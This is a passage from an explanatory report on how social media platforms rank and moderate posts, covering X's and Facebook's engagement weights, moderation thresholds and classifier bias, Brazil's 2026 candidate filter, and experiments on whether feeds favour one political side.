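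That rise is smaller than it looks. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of the sums unchanged. X also raised the weight of a like, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" had about 86 times the weight of a like in August and about 79 times in December. If a reply still has a weight of 5, "not interested" went from 8.6 to 11 times the weight of a reply. The kitchen would then score about 0.065 and the taunt about 0.153, so the taunt would still come first, by a smaller margin.

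In November X also added labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. X says its ranking system doesn't count predicted replies to posts labelled as reply bait. Without those replies, the taunt would have a negative total and rank below the kitchen post. The public code omits one of the switches for this rule, so it is unclear whether the rule is on. If it is, X no longer treats every reply as equally good, and the order of the two posts depends on whether software classifies the taunt as reply bait.

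Publication may have made such a rule more useful. After the August release, Social Media Today advised brands to aim for posts that people will share by copying the link. An author who follows this advice can raise the predicted probability of that kind of share without making the post more valuable to readers.

The release is a limited record of X's values. X published the training code for Phoenix with synthetic data instead of user records, so outsiders can read the weights but cannot reproduce the probabilities those weights multiply. In *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German institute for media research, doubts that publishing part of the code will bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in setting priorities is unclear.

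### Twitter's weights in 2023

X had published ranking weights once before, in the spring of 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found them in a file released with the code. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75 retweets. Twitter also multiplied each weight by the predicted probability of that action.

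Twitter soon replaced weights in its published code with current ones. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the company's engineers said the weights users had found were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive. Published code can therefore differ from the running system. In the revised ranking formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5, half the earlier figure.

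| Version | Weight of a reply divided by weight of a like |
|---|---|
| Twitter, first published file, 2023 | 54 |
| Twitter, revised file, 2023 | 27 |
| X, August 2026 | 10 |
| X, August 2026, between mutual follows | 40 |

The ratio fell a long way, though changes in how often people reply, or in how the models estimate this, could explain some of the drop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It said more explicit controls would be better, and warned that platforms change their weights frequently.

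*Engagement Weight Calculator*, another analysis of the older code, shows that each weight was a setting that staff could change without installing new software. They could set the weight for an answered reply anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so the same code could have ranked posts higher or lower for prompting conversation.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Allen remarked that Twitter's emphasis on replies was very similar to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a change that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018. Zuckerberg said that Facebook would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media, because research had linked talking with people one cares about to greater well-being, and passive viewing to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

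In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal described the system behind the change, using internal documents that Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook. The company gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment. It then multiplied the points based on how closely the two people interacting were connected. According to the documents, Facebook also made the change to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017.

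A formula that gives a comment thirty times the credit of a like rewards furious comments as much as kind ones. Facebook's own researchers soon warned that the approach was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and that publishers and parties were turning towards outrage. One Polish party told the company that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and it blamed the new ranking. The party had a reason to blame Facebook, and its account is not experimental evidence, but the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in several countries. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That fairly answers the claim that the formula caused the divisions, but not the narrower claim that it rewarded parties for negative posts.

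Facebook introduced reactions such as "love", "haha" and "angry" in 2016. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post found that from 2017 it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. A reaction takes a little more effort than a like, so the company treated it as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression. Some staff warned early on that this could favour controversial posts and increase spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

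Facebook reversed the policy in stages. It lowered the weight of the angry reaction more than once and set it to zero in September 2020. The company's researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active on the site as before. In spring 2020, Facebook had also reduced the boost it gave to posts on politics and health when it predicted that people would reshare them many times over. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this reduction to other subjects if it meant a significant loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure the company had adopted two years earlier. In August 2021, Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

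## How do moderation filters turn moral and political judgements into rules and thresholds?

A filter can remove a post from a feed, whereas a ranking weight only moves it up or down. Before a filter removes a post, people at the platform make a series of choices, and other people could reasonably have made each one differently. They write a policy, have raters label examples of posts that break it, train a classifier on those examples, set a threshold, choose what happens to posts that score above it and decide who may appeal.

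### Policies and their exceptions

The written policy determines what counts as a violation. Meta bans "praise" and "support" of dangerous organisations, and defines those organisations largely by the US government's lists of terrorist groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). The lists include political movements with armed wings, such as Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. Human Rights Watch accepts that a platform should prohibit incitement to violence, but argues that this policy in effect bans many posts that endorse major Palestinian political movements.

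Exceptions also involve political judgements. The Intercept (2022) found that Meta's internal rules made allowances for content about the war in Ukraine, but none for Palestinian victims of Israeli violence. X can leave up a rule-breaking post by an elected official or a candidate, behind a warning and with less reach, if the post helps the public understand a matter of concern. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a plan filed with Brazil's electoral court, adds that X will rarely do this for falsehoods about how, when or where to vote.

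Companies that write hate-speech policies also have to decide whether to protect all groups equally. Facebook's policy treated contempt for white people or men the same as contempt for anyone else. In December 2020, Elizabeth Dwoskin, Nitasha Tiku and Heather Kelly of The Washington Post reported that the company was reworking its software to give more weight to the attacks it considered most harmful, including slurs against Black people, Muslims and Jews. The software would no longer automatically delete comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans", which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The written policy still banned such comments, and users could still report them.

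### Labels and the classifiers trained on them

A classifier learns to imitate its raters' labels, including any mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues tested whether this had happened with African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. They used an existing model to estimate the dialect of each tweet from its words in two public collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive".

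The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. The second classifier wrongly marked 26% and 5% as abusive. The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English because raters had labelled most of those tweets offensive. A developer who compared only accuracy between dialects would have missed the disparity in false positives.

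In a further experiment, Sap and colleagues asked paid raters to label tweets again. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect, or its author's likely race, were less likely to say a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This suggests that some of the original labels came from raters misreading the dialect. However, the study tested research classifiers and didn't measure what any platform's own software did.

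Later studies confirmed the pattern and looked for its causes. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found it in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. Camille Harris and colleagues (2022) removed profanity from tweets in African American English and found that classifiers marked roughly 20% to 30% fewer of them as hateful, abusive or offensive, so word choice explains part of the gap. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues (2021) had limited success removing the bias during training and more promising results from correcting the labels.

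X says it is changing its review process so that human reviewers answer a series of set questions about a post and compare it with posts that earlier reviewers found in violation, rather than judging it at once. This should make reviewers more consistent, but they will also repeat any bias in the stored examples more consistently.

### Deriving a threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates that a comment has a probability p of breaking the rules. If the platform removes it, there is a probability of 1 − p that the comment was innocent, and a wrongful removal costs W. If the platform leaves it up, there is a probability of p that it was a violation, and a missed violation costs M. Removal has the lower expected cost when

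(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), so the platform should remove the comment when

p > W / (W + M)

The costs W and M have no natural unit, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. A threshold of T therefore implies that W / M = T / (1 − T).

| Threshold | Implied cost of a wrongful removal | Innocent comments among 100 exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
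| 80% | 4 times a missed violation | 20 |
| 40% | Two-thirds of a missed violation | 60 |
| 25% | One-third of a missed violation | 75 |

Kraemer and her colleagues showed that choosing between such errors is a value judgement, and the formula expresses that judgement as a number. Facebook's change in 2020, for instance, amounted to setting a higher M for some target groups than for others.

Companies rarely write down W and M. X came fairly close in its plan for the Brazilian court, where it rated the severity of twelve election risks. It gave misleading information about the election a 3, and gave moderation errors and the side effects of content policies on free speech a 2 each. X put misleading information in its top priority group and the other two in its lowest. These ratings describe whole categories of harm rather than single posts, so they don't determine a threshold. X also wrote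 them for a court that had demanded a plan to protect the election.

### Meta's thresholds in the Palestinian territories

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Meta responded by tightening its automatic filters. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the change using internal documents. Meta normally hid a comment when its software was 80% certain of a violation. It first halved this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, then lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren gives these figures in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that quotes the report, as does Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

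If the software's probabilities were accurate, Meta had gone from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as a third as bad, a twelvefold change. The difference between Palestinians and their neighbours was smaller. The neighbours' 40% threshold implies that a wrongly hidden comment is two-thirds as bad as a missed violation, so the lower threshold for Palestinians halved the implied harm of wrongly hiding a comment.

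A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold there to match its results in other places. Under the formula, a higher rate of violations doesn't by itself justify a lower threshold, because more comments will score above the old one and the software will already hide more. A lower threshold would make sense if missed violations did more damage there, or if Meta wanted users in every region to see about the same amount of abuse. The second aim would treat readers equally but not speakers, since a comment scoring 30% would be hidden if it came from Ramallah and left up if it came from Beirut.

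These calculations assume that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that a quarter of the comments it scores at 25% break the rules. This may be false, because Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect and sometimes had too little Hebrew data to work well. If the scores for Palestinian Arabic were far too low, and 80% of comments scored at 25% were violations, the new threshold would have implied the same W and M as the old one. If the scores were too high, the threshold was even harsher than it looks. Fluent speakers could check the calibration by reviewing a random sample of comments with scores near 25%.

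Meta's Oversight Board, an external body the company created to review its moderation decisions, later concluded that the lower thresholds reduced the risk of harmful content but also made Meta more likely to remove valuable posts that broke no rules, as Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict* reports. According to the decision's text on CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Meta had still not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December 2023. However, it had stopped giving users a "strike", which can count towards a suspension, when software removed a video because it matched one in a bank of prohibited videos. This lowers W, because a mistaken removal then loses the user a post but doesn't put the account at risk.

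### Meta's changes in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta moved the other way. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta would require much more confidence before removing a post. It would focus its automatic scanning on serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. It would also end most demotions of posts that its software predicted might break a rule. These changes raised W relative to M in the formula.

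Meta changed its written policy at the same time. It lifted restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and the new policy allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. A higher threshold alone could not have had the same effect, because the software would still have removed such posts when it was confident enough that they broke the rules, and under the new policy they don't. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users.

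Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. One would expect a higher threshold to produce fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations. But Meta changed several things at once, so these figures can't isolate the threshold's effect, and they all come from Meta itself.

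### Demotion and X's two sets of rules

A platform that can demote posts as well as remove them needs more than one threshold. Suppose that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and that demoting an innocent post is half as bad as a missed violation. Suppose also that demotion prevents half the harm of a violation. The platform then does best to leave a post alone if the probability that it breaks the rules is below 50%, demote it between 50% and 87.5%, and remove it above that. If the platform could only remove posts or leave them up, it would remove them from 80%. Demotion therefore spares posts between 80% and 87.5% from removal, but it also affects posts between 50% and 80%, which the platform would otherwise have left alone.

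X states this preference for demotion explicitly in its plan, saying that free expression is a human right but that having X amplify one's speech is not. X can keep a post out of search results, trending topics and both of its main feeds, or restrict it to the author's profile. It can also move a reply lower in a conversation or turn off likes and reposts.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's visibility system checks posts after ranking and can show a post, put it behind a warning that the viewer can tap through, or drop it. Dropping a post can also remove the replies that depend on it. X applies stricter rules, with 26 more checks, when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so it can drop a post from a stranger's feed and still show it to a follower. Some of the stricter checks use classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also produces more false alarms.

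The two sets of rules reflect a judgement about W. Followers have asked to see an author's posts, so wrongly hiding one deprives them of something they wanted, while a stranger won't notice the loss. This is reasonable from the viewer's side, but being hidden from strangers most harms authors who are just starting out and have few followers.

Platforms can also demote a whole subject. Snurb (2026), a media researcher's blog, reports on Bruna Paroni's study of the 2024 São Paulo mayoral election, held when Meta was reducing political content in feeds most strongly. A classifier for this purpose estimates whether a post is political, not whether it breaks a rule, so even a perfect one would demote accurate and polite posts by candidates.

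### X's filter for Brazil's 2026 elections

On 16 August 2026, the first day of Brazil's official campaign, X switched on a filter that keeps candidates' posts out of the For You feed of anyone who doesn't follow them. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court requires every platform with a recommender system to do this. According to The Brazilian Report (2026), Brazilian electoral law treats campaign exposure as a limited resource that candidates must account for, and the court doesn't want recommender systems to give it away free. Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo para impedir que perfil de candidato* (2026) says the aim is to reduce the chance that companies' algorithms treat candidates unequally.

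Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called the filter "censorship". Renata Gil, a judge who directs the court's international affairs, replied that the court had not asked X to remove anything, only to stop recommending candidates to people who don't follow them. Posts stay on candidates' profiles and in search results, but a state ordered the filter, and it limits who sees political speech. Whether that is censorship depends on whether the word covers limits on reach as well as removal.

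Treating every candidate alike also has unequal effects. A candidate with two million followers keeps that audience, while a newcomer loses the main way of finding one. Brazilian law lets candidates pay to reach more people if they include the campaign's tax number, but X bans political advertising in Brazil, so a newcomer can't buy an audience on X either.

The filter needs only a list of accounts, not a classifier or threshold, but within days the list was reported to be incomplete. Abramo (2026), in *X limita alcance de candidatos, mas deixa Nikolas e aliados fora*, reported on 25 August that X had left out some candidates, including the right-wing politician Nikolas Ferreira and his allies. X could still recommend them to strangers while it held back their rivals. X updated the filter the next day. The court then gave X 24 hours to explain its handling of more than 1,500 candidate accounts,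 according to the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026). By 31 August, X was arguing that the rule had gaps and asking for it to be suspended, as Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026) reports. The omissions show how an incomplete list can make a rule meant to treat candidates equally favour some of them, though they don't prove that X intended to favour anyone.

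### Language models as moderators

A large language model can check a post against a policy written in ordinary words, so a platform can change the policy without collecting newly labelled posts. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun to use language models to give some posts a second check before acting. According to X's plan, the company uses them to classify and annotate posts, alongside older classifiers and more than a thousand human reviewers.

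Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) describes a system in X's published code that looks for coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags suspicious replies in a thread. Fixed rules then discard the result if, for example, the model flagged only one post or the thread's author has already answered the suspected account. If the result passes these rules, the software sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that can limit its visibility. The system skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so it does not protect small accounts from this type of spam.

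Outsiders can see these rules, but X withheld the instructions given to the model to make the system harder to game. *What’s missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, adds that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. Without the real cutoffs, nobody outside X can calculate the trade-offs they imply.

Tests of language models as moderators have found substantial error rates. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) had GPT-3.5 apply the rules of 95 Reddit communities. Its median accuracy was 64%, and in the median community 83% of the comments it flagged broke the rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to whatever policy a developer supplies. In its own test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every judgement was right. The larger model succeeded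 46% of the time and GPT-5 43%.

A better model doesn't settle what counts as hate, though newer models may well make fewer errors. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems often rated the same sentence differently, and these differences were larger for some groups than for others. A platform can therefore change how well it protects a group by switching models, without changing its policy.

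### Appeals and the two opposite complaints

X says it notifies users when it restricts their posts and lets them appeal. In August 2026 it also released a tool that shows people the labels on their accounts and posts. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* found that the tool doesn't reveal every demotion. X's code exempts some accounts from the reply-spam label but can still set the ranking score of their replies to zero. The tool has no label to show these users, so they can't learn from it that X demoted their replies. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) argues that people can contest a classification only if they know about it.

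Appeals can also fail when users know what happened. In over 300 of the cases that Human Rights Watch documented, users showed that they couldn't appeal a restriction on their account. People who want a post removed have had similar problems. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* describes three posts about Israel and Palestine that users had reported. When Meta left the posts up, the users appealed, and an automated tool led Meta to close the appeals without human review.

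The main evidence for excessive removal in this conflict comes from the same Human Rights Watch report. The organisation asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. It verified 1,050 cases from October and November 2023, nearly all of them on Facebook and Instagram. In 1,049 cases, peaceful posts supporting Palestine were removed or suppressed, and the remaining case involved a post supporting Israel. The cases are good evidence that Meta wrongly restricted many posts. But because people chose whether to submit them, they can't be used to estimate how often this happened or to compare the two sides. Human Rights Watch warns that they may not reflect the overall pattern.

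In 2026, Meta faced complaints in Brazil about both wrongful removals and missed violations. In June, the national federation of journalists condemned the growing removal of profiles linked to independent news sites, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Brazilian journalism group reports removals of social media profiles* (2026). In August, Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reported that Meta had failed to catch election disinformation in test advertisements. Amnesty had submitted fourteen, seven with false claims about candidates or electoral institutions and seven with false information about matters such as when and how to vote. This is direct evidence of missed violations, since Amnesty knew that every advertisement was false. But the sample was small, and Meta may check advertisements differently from ordinary posts.

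Both complaints can be true, because a classifier that understands a language poorly will both miss violations and flag innocent posts. Moving the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other, while better labels or a better model can reduce both. To measure the errors, a platform would have to check random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up, separately for each language. Meta said it removed more than two million pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content in the days after 7 October, but The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) notes that the company didn't break down the figure.

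## Do ranking systems favour one political side?

People who call a feed politically biased may mean that it shows more posts from one side, that it changes its users' opinions, or that someone built it to help that side. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can test what a feed shows by comparing it with another feed, such as a chronological one. To find out whether it changes opinions, they have to assign people to different feeds at random and question them afterwards. Evidence of intention has to come mainly from documents, code and testimony. Proof that a company meant to help one side would not show that its feed changed opinions, or vice versa.

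### An experiment on X

The strongest evidence of an effect on opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to the For You feed or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X lets users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment.

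About three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, so the study was effectively two experiments. One compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

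Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model labelled the posts by political leaning and type of author.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
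| From liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| From conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and the share of liberal posts by about 3%. The algorithmic For You feed still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Of the participants, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans, and many followed accounts they agreed with. The conservative tilt appears only in comparison with the chronological feed, so someone who counted only the posts in the For You feeds would have concluded that X favoured liberals.

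The algorithm also cut posts from news outlets by more than half, and by nearly the same proportion for liberal and conservative outlets. Because the participants' chronological feeds contained more posts from liberal outlets, those outlets lost more posts. An algorithm that ranks news outlets below other kinds of author can therefore shift the political balance of a feed even if it takes no account of politics.

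The next table shows the effects on the participants themselves in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. Positive numbers on the attitude questions mean a conservative shift.

| Measure | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Views on the criminal investigations into Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
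| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party identification did not change, and neither did their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards one party than the other. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

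### The accounts people keep following

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant political effects. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Users follow some of the strangers whose posts appear in the For You feed, and they keep seeing those accounts' posts after switching to the chronological feed.

The researchers tested this by looking at which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the other group. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

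If this explanation is right, a chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm, which suggested some of the accounts in it. Comparing a long-standing user's chronological and algorithmic feeds would then understate how much the algorithm has changed what that person sees.

The main weakness is that only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching the algorithm on had to be estimated from this group. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for just 556 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. The estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise, because 3,759 people began with it on. Its margin of error is about 0.04, which rules out a liberal shift as large as the conservative one.

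The two groups also differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were older, more often had a degree and more often used X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the data to make the groups alike on traits like these, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who like to control their feed might react more strongly to losing that control. The explanation based on followed accounts is therefore plausible and has some direct support, but the experiment doesn't establish that it explains the whole asymmetry.

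### Earlier results from Meta and Twitter

Before this study, the best-known experiment had found no political effect. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change political attitudes either.

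The results from Meta and X are compatible, because Guess and colleagues only tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed, and leaving it had no measurable effect on X either. Neither study shows how starting to use a ranked feed would have affected people on Facebook, and by 2020 few people there had never used one. Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether fit the explanation based on followed accounts, since those people also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one such experiment that reduced polarisation in 2018. Another lowered reported support for Trump in 2020, but that result missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

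A study that measures only polarisation could fail to detect a shift towards one political side. Polarisation is the distance between two sides, so a feed that moved both in the same direction could leave it unchanged.

Critics have also questioned Guess and colleagues' use of Facebook's algorithmic feed as a baseline. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to this feed, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the original paper didn't report these changes. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around the time of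 the emergency changes. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from temporary measures rather than Facebook's normal ranking.

The two figures are hard to compare because Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. The study periods also overlap only partly.

This criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency changes removed misinformation from the algorithmic feed, the two feeds differed more than usual in how much misinformation they showed, yet the two groups' attitudes did not diverge. But the changes may also have affected other kinds of posts, so the experiment can't establish how Facebook's normal ranking affects opinions. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better while researchers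 are studying it. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, which reduces this risk, but they could not have detected a change to the algorithm during their study.

Twitter had examined its own feed before Musk bought the company. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, used this group to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts, and Twitter released the results in October 2021. In six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it increased the reach of Liberal politicians' posts by 43% and of Conservatives' posts by 167%.

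The audit measured reach, not opinions, and did not identify the cause of the difference, even with access to Twitter's data. The tilt existed before Musk owned the company, so his politics can't explain it, though they could still have affected X's feed later.

### Audits of the 2024 American election

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) used automated accounts that posed as TikTok users. They created 21 accounts a week and gave them virtual locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

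The researchers analysed 323 runs with about 284,000 recommended videos. Accounts with a Republican history received about 11.8% more videos favouring their own side than accounts with a Democratic history did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Ibrahim said in PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that the skew was concentrated in anti-Democratic videos shown to Democratic accounts.

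In TikTok's recommendations, the Republican share of political videos was about 20 percentage points higher than the Democratic share. To test whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain this gap, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated 48 feeds that chose videos in proportion to public measures such as likes, comments, shares and followers. Most of these feeds leaned Democratic.

The simulations could not include how long people watched each video, because only TikTok has that information. The researchers calculated that, to explain the skew, an unmeasured form of engagement such as watch time would have to differ between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes did. This does not rule out such an explanation, because if likes differed very little, 98 times that difference could still be small.

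Democrats might, for instance, spend longer watching attacks on their own party than Republicans spend watching attacks on theirs. The automated accounts had no opinions, but TikTok's recommender would still show them such attacks if people with similar viewing histories tended to watch those videos. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of this in the comments, where Democrats were no more active on Republican videos than Republicans were on Democratic ones, but many people watch videos without commenting. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes a similar suggestion from a researcher who studied users' values on X, that Democrats there may engage more often with posts they disagree with.

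The same laboratory had earlier found a left-leaning bias in YouTube's American recommendations, according to *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 U.S. presidential race, study finds*. Ranking therefore doesn't favour the right on every platform.

The evidence about X in 2024 is weaker. The media researchers Graham and Andrejevic looked for a change in the reach of posts around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138% afterwards, and his account gained more than others, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*. Other conservative accounts also became more visible relative to progressive ones. But a gunman had tried to kill Trump that day, and Musk had just become a leading figure in the campaign. Comparing his account with others controls for a general rise in the use of X, but not for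 greater public interest in Musk. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that they can't be sure of the cause without access to X's system.

The same difficulty affects Harwell and Merrill's Washington Post analysis, *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*. They examined 100 congressional accounts, half from each party, and found that nearly all of the most widely spread posts came from Republicans. But Republicans were also posting more and gaining more followers, and either fact could explain much of the difference.

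### Claims that X favours Democrats

Some conservatives believe that X favours the left. Schneider (2025), in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, argues that X still promotes Democratic members of Congress at the expense of Republicans. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, makes a similar claim about the press in *X Includes Zero Right-Leaning Media Outlets* (2025). It gives left-leaning outlets an average "visibility score" of 83 out of 100 and right-leaning outlets 72.

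The center based these scores on ratings from the chatbot Grok, not on data from X's ranking system. It asked Grok to rate each outlet from 0 to 100 for mass appeal, reputation, toxicity and ability to keep followers. It also asked Grok how much each rating should count. It repeated the ratings on three days and averaged them.

The Media Research Center had used Grok in the same way for members of Congress in 2024. Senate Democrats averaged 82.4 and Senate Republicans 66.8, according to The Western Journal's *Alarming Report X Twitter Still Suppressing Conservatives Boosting Leftists*.

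A chatbot can produce a plausible reputation score for an outlet without access to the score X uses, if X uses one. Averaging three answers makes the result more stable but not more accurate. The center reports that the share of right-leaning outlets below a supposed cutoff fell from 75% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, and concludes that X reduced its censorship, but a newer version of Grok could also explain the drop.

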